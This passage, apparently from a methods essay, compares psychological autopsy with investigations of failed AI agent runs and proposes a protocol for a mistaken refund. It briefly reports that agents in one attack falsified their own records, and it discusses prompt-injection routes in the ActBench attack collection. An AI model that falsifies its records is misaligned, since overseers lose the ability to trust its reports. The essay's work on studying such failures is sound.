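How strongly the psychological evidence implicated Hartwig depended on the technical evidence. Suppose, using invented figures that favor the Navy's case, that a profile like his fits 90% of sailors who would blow up their own turret and only 1% of other sailors. Finding the profile would then multiply the odds of a deliberate act by 90. If the physical evidence alone left an even chance that Hartwig, the gun captain, caused the explosion deliberately, the profile would raise the probability to about 99%. If it left one chance in 1,000, the profile would raise the probability to only about 8%. The profile looked almost conclusive while the Navy believed it had ruled out an accident, but not after Sandia found a possible accidental cause.

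Nobody knew the real percentages either. A study of many suicides can use a comparison group to find out how common a trait is among other people. The Navy did look into other crew members, but it began that inquiry because it already suspected Hartwig. Investigators who search one man's life thoroughly enough will usually find something that fits their suspicion, and they may give less weight to what doesn't. Hartwig had come off the firing roster because he was about to transfer, and his superiors put him back only the night before the explosion, which would have left him little time to plan it.

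Errors that might average out across a group can't do so in a single case. In Hartwig's, a withdrawn statement and the missing date of an insurance policy both made him look guiltier. Researchers can repeat a group study with new people, but nobody can repeat the explosion, so a later inquiry has to use whatever evidence the first one kept. On the Iowa, sailors had thrown damaged equipment overboard and removed the dead without accurately recording where they lay.

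Poythress and colleagues proposed limits on the use of such reconstructions. Otto and colleagues urged clinicians to be cautious because nobody had shown that either equivocal death analysis or psychological autopsy was reliable and valid. Later tests have mainly concerned diagnoses.

### In court

US federal courts apply the Daubert standard to expert evidence. A judge considers, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use and whether other experts accept it. In *Standardizing the Psychological Autopsy*, Snider, Hane and Berman (2006) say that the lack of a standard procedure and the difficulty of establishing reliability and validity are significant problems in legal settings. A standard procedure would help meet the requirement for controlling standards, but finding the error rate for judgements about intention would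 still require cases in which the person's intention is known.

Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, in *The Psychological Autopsy*, are more favourable to the method. They describe how experts have used it in civil disputes over medical malpractice, workers' compensation and defective products. Courts in these cases usually have to decide whether someone's conduct was closely enough connected with a suicide to make them liable, and the paper identifies five standards they have used. Many civil claims need only be shown to be more likely true than not, so uncertain evidence can legitimately affect the result.

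Criminal trials require stronger evidence because the facts must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. *Psychological Autopsy in Small Penis Syndrome* (Sathasivam, Wijetunga and colleagues, 2023) describes a motorcyclist in Sri Lanka who died in a head-on collision with a lorry. The police held the lorry driver, who denied responsibility. The motorcyclist had a long history of anxiety about his body, with signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, and witnesses said he could have turned away but didn't. Sathasivam and colleagues couldn't rule out suicide, but they considered the evidence too weak to establish a link in a criminal trial. That evidence might still help the driver, since he would only have to raise a doubt about his guilt.

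Turkish courts generally treat psychological autopsy as expert opinion, and Kaya and colleagues report that its weight can vary between cases and experts.

Recent reviews have not settled the dispute. Johal, Appleby and Turnbull found in *Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024) that several problems with the method persist, and recommended ways to develop it. Kaya and colleagues (2026) think its value is in organising uncertain evidence openly, and that it should not produce definitive conclusions. They see promise in messages and search histories, which can record behaviour as it happened, but warn that analysts may mistake a statistical pattern for a psychological cause. Even an accurate record can be ambiguous. Someone whose messages become calmer may be recovering, or may feel relieved after deciding to die.

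## Shared biases and the safeguards that carry over

Psychological autopsy and the investigation of an agent both work back from a known ending, but they differ in what investigators can check.

| | Psychological autopsy | Investigation of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person who has died | A finished run of a model that may still be available |
| Witnesses | Relatives, friends and professionals | The agent's own reasoning and later answers, other agents, staff |
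| Records | Medical, police and personal papers, often with long gaps | Transcript and logs, nearly complete if the developer kept them |
| Comparison cases | Living people, or people who died suddenly in other ways | Successful runs of the same task by the same agent |
| Test of cause | Comparison between groups | Replay with one change, against a placebo |
| Typical bias | Informants reinterpret the past to explain the death | Readers look for a mistake because the run failed, or accept the agent's view of events |

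An investigator studying an agent's failure has better records than one conducting a psychological autopsy. Relatives may reinterpret the past after a death, but software writes the transcript during the run, so the failure can't affect the earlier entries. Nobody can rerun a person's last week, but the agent's investigator can start the same model from the same point 50 times and correct the policy in half of the runs.

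The agent wrote much of its own record, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified theirs. A psychiatrist may sympathise too much with a dead patient, but an AI analyst may be a copy of the model it is investigating, as in the inquiry into that attack, and share its blind spots.

Models can also leave their own mistakes uncorrected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The shop should therefore also give the transcript to a fresh reader, rather than rely on asking the agent to review its work in the same conversation.

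### Judging with the outcome known

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read short accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judge how likely various outcomes had been. People who knew which outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they hadn't known. This effect, called hindsight bias, would make the date on the old policy in the refund case look harder to miss than it was.

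Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) demonstrated a related effect, outcome bias, in which a decision's result affects how people judge its quality. Their participants thought better of a doctor's decision to operate when the patient survived than when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Someone with this bias would call the refund checker careless for approving a wrong amount, but would not criticize an equally quick approval that turned out well.

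An investigator's method can also determine which causes they find. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident-investigation manuals and concluded that investigators tend to find causes that fit their manual's assumptions, then fix what they found. They studied manuals and didn't run an experiment, but the point applies directly to agents. An investigator searching for the decisive step won't report that nobody had the job of deleting old policies, but one using Ezell and colleagues' wider scheme could.

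Tests of language models have given mixed results. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, first gave models 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told the models that one outcome had happened and asked them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone. Fischhoff's participants gave estimates that were too high, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates, on average, than when they didn't know the outcome. Allowing for chance error, the minimum shortfall ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings.

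When Jhang left out the request to ignore the outcome, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 for Gemini at its higher reasoning setting. The models may have been overcorrecting, or they may have seen these public test items in training; Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Either way, asking a model to ignore the outcome did not restore the answer it gave when it didn't know the outcome.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models learn the wrong lesson from bad luck. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent had two tools to choose from. A log of past runs showed success rates of 80% to 93% for one tool and 50% to 70% for the other. The agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model read the record of that run and wrote a lesson. A fresh copy of the model then received the log, the news of the failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next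 run.

Across 11 models, the copies chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Most of the effect came from tasks with no statement in the log that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had broken. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

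The instructions for writing the lesson probably contributed. They came from an existing system that uses one set after a success and another after a failure, and the failure set includes a request for recovery procedures. The rate fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. It fell to 3.1% with a single set of instructions for both outcomes that let the writer conclude nothing needed to change. This is another reason to give a reader of failed runs a "none of these" option.

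Neither experiment directly tests hindsight in failure attribution. A direct test would give the same readers the same long transcripts, with the outcome shown in some cases and hidden in others. A 2024 experiment that Nakayashiki cites found much larger hindsight effects in models than in people, but it concerned legal responsibility.

A reader's explanation may not reveal what influenced its judgment. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers labeled answers as, for example, recent or from an expert. The labels changed which answers the models preferred, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the labels. It is therefore safer to withhold the outcome from the reader than to show it and check the explanation for signs of bias.

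### Why failed runs need successful ones beside them

A fault that appears in every failed run may also be common in successful ones. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 runs by teams of agents. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, they reported that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Someone who read only the failed runs could easily blame missing checks for every failure.

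The success rates assumed for the refund agent illustrate the problem. In 1,000 similar requests, it would open the outdated policy 400 times. The checker would question about 178 of those cases and approve the other 222, and the agent would then catch its own mistake in 22 of the approved cases and overpay in 200. That leaves 800 correct refunds for comparison:

| | Overpayments (200) | All correct refunds (800) | Correct refunds where the agent opened the old policy (200) |
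|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the old policy | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Checker approved without a question | 100% | 78% | 11% |

In the overpayments alone, opening the old policy and the checker's approval look equally suspicious. Compared with all correct refunds, opening the old policy stands out, while the approval looks fairly ordinary because the checker had nothing to question in most of those runs. The approval stands out only when compared with runs where the agent had also opened the old policy. To judge a step, an investigator should therefore compare runs that were alike up to that step.

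Including successful runs in a review also shows how readily a reader finds fault. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful coding runs with the 47 failures they studied and asked four models to mark the first mistake, if there was one. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator did the same for 30 of the failures and all ten successes, without knowing the outcomes.

| Reader | Marked a mistake in failed runs | Marked a mistake in successful runs | Difference |
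|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 40% | 37 points |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 30% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, outcome hidden | 63% | 0% | 63 points |
| Human, outcome hidden | 77% | 10% | 67 points |

These figures are rough because there were only ten successful runs. An agent can also make a real mistake and still succeed. But in runs by a second, weaker agent, the two GPT-6 models marked a mistake in all ten successes and in all but one of 60 failures, so whether they found a mistake gave almost no information about whether the run had failed.

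Hiding the outcome wasn't the only difference between the last two readers and the others, so the table can't show how much it helped. These two readers also weren't especially good at finding the turning point. Shen and colleagues used replay to test some of the steps they had marked, and the chance of success hadn't fallen at 9 of the 12 tested steps marked by Claude or 5 of the 10 marked by the human.

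Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, made the comparison more exact by pairing each faulty run with the sound run it came from. In a simulated customer-support desk, a program introduced one fault at a time, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. The score subtracts the reader's false alarms:

$$\text{paired discrimination} = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their sound originals flagged}$$

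Four of the six kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A small model that saw only the customer's request and that reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so its score for detecting faults was zero.

When the same model could see every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 sound runs. It still missed 82% of the invented promises that the program had added to final replies. An even smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also flagged every sound one. Both models are old, so their error rates may not apply to current models, but an investigator can calculate the same score for any reader.

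Some benchmarks reward indiscriminate blame. Aegis tests whether a model can identify which agents in a team were at fault. Xu and Gao found that naming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost as much as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only a completely correct list counted, naming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

The mix of cases in a benchmark can also create an apparent cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined how malicious content reached the agents in successful attacks from ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. In 84.9% of 9,199 such runs, it came in a response from a service the agent was using. But 225 of the 266 test cases they could classify (84.6%) delivered the attack that way, so service responses would account for most successful attacks even if they were no more dangerous than other routes. There were about 35 successful attacks per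 test case for service responses and 34 for other routes. After adjusting for the kind of attack and behaviour, they obtained an odds ratio of 1.15, with a 95% range of 0.63 to 2.02, which is too uncertain to tell which route is more dangerous.

The mix of planted and natural failures can also decide which investigative method looks best. On AFTraj, which contains both, a probe scored slightly higher overall than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Xu and Gao calculated that the probe would lose its lead if planted errors made up less than 63% of the failures, and the actual share is 66%. On natural failures alone, DeepSeek was right in 54.5% of cases and the probe in 30.9%, so the probe's higher overall score is a poor reason for a company to use it on real incidents.

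Kirgis and colleagues advise researchers to start by counting how often a label occurs in successful and in failed runs. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in the successful runs, the definition may be wrong, or something else may be determining the outcome. They also recommend checking a sample of the labels, preferably from runs not used to write the definition.

### A protocol for the refund

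The shop could combine these precautions in seven steps. Researchers have tested some of them on agents, while others are borrowed from older fields.

1. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone tidies the document store, the shop copies the transcript, the exact input to each model call, the search and payment logs, both policies and the model's version and settings. *Tested on agents:* complete records helped readers find the labelled step in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

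2. **Write down rival explanations first.** Besides confusion and a knowing violation, the shop lists a search that returned only the old file and a new policy that wasn't yet in force, and notes what each explanation predicts. *Borrowed from experimental science:* researchers have investigated agents this way, but haven't measured whether it makes their verdicts more accurate.

3. **Include matched successful runs.** The shop collects correct refunds for similarly late returns, including some in which the agent opened the old policy and recovered. If there are too few, it can produce more in a test copy of its systems. *Tested on agents* as a way to expose false alarms, by Shen and colleagues and Mohammadi.

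4. **Hide the outcome from some readers.** They receive failed and successful runs in random order, each cut off before the payment, with both policies available to consult. Other readers see whole runs, because a late step can expose an early error. If only the second group calls the checker careless, hindsight may be the reason. *Mostly borrowed from psychology:* Kirgis and colleagues withheld test results from their AI judges, but didn't compare the same judges with and without them.

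5. **Use independent readers.** The shop chooses models from different developers and at least one person, and shows none of them another's verdict. *Partly tested on agents:* Shen and colleagues found that their two GPT-6 models gave the same answer for 52 of 57 runs, while the most similar pair of other models did so for 21. Two closely related readers may therefore add little more than one. The reason for separating them comes from other judging tasks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), an earlier score left in view shifted models' judgements, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case tested.

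6. **Replay with a placebo.** The shop restarts the agent after step 1, with the current policy in some replays and the old one in the others. Five of each would probably be too few to rule out chance, but with 20 of each, a result of 20 successes against 10 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand. *Tested on agents:* Canale and Soulis showed that placebo replays often succeed unaided.

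7. **Report confidence separately for each finding.** *Borrowed from the dispute over psychological autopsy,* where good agreement about a diagnosis left a person's intention uncertain. Its value for agents is untested.

If the replays came out as expected and the agent's reasoning mentioned only the old policy, the shop's report might look like this:

| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
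| Events: the agent read the old policy and paid $120 | High | The transcript agrees with the document store's and payment service's logs |
| Turning point: step 2 or step 4 | High that the run went wrong between them, low for choosing one | The answer depends on the definition, and the measured drops in success are close |
| Causes: the old file was still available, and the checker had no policy of its own | High for the file, moderate for the checker | Replay tested the file directly, while matched runs only suggest that the checker mattered |
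| Intention: the agent didn't know the policy was out of date | Low | An agent that noticed the date and didn't mention it could have left the same transcript |

The shop can delete the old file and give the checker its own copy of the current policy without resolving the last row. But it would need a better answer about intention before trusting the same model with larger payments.
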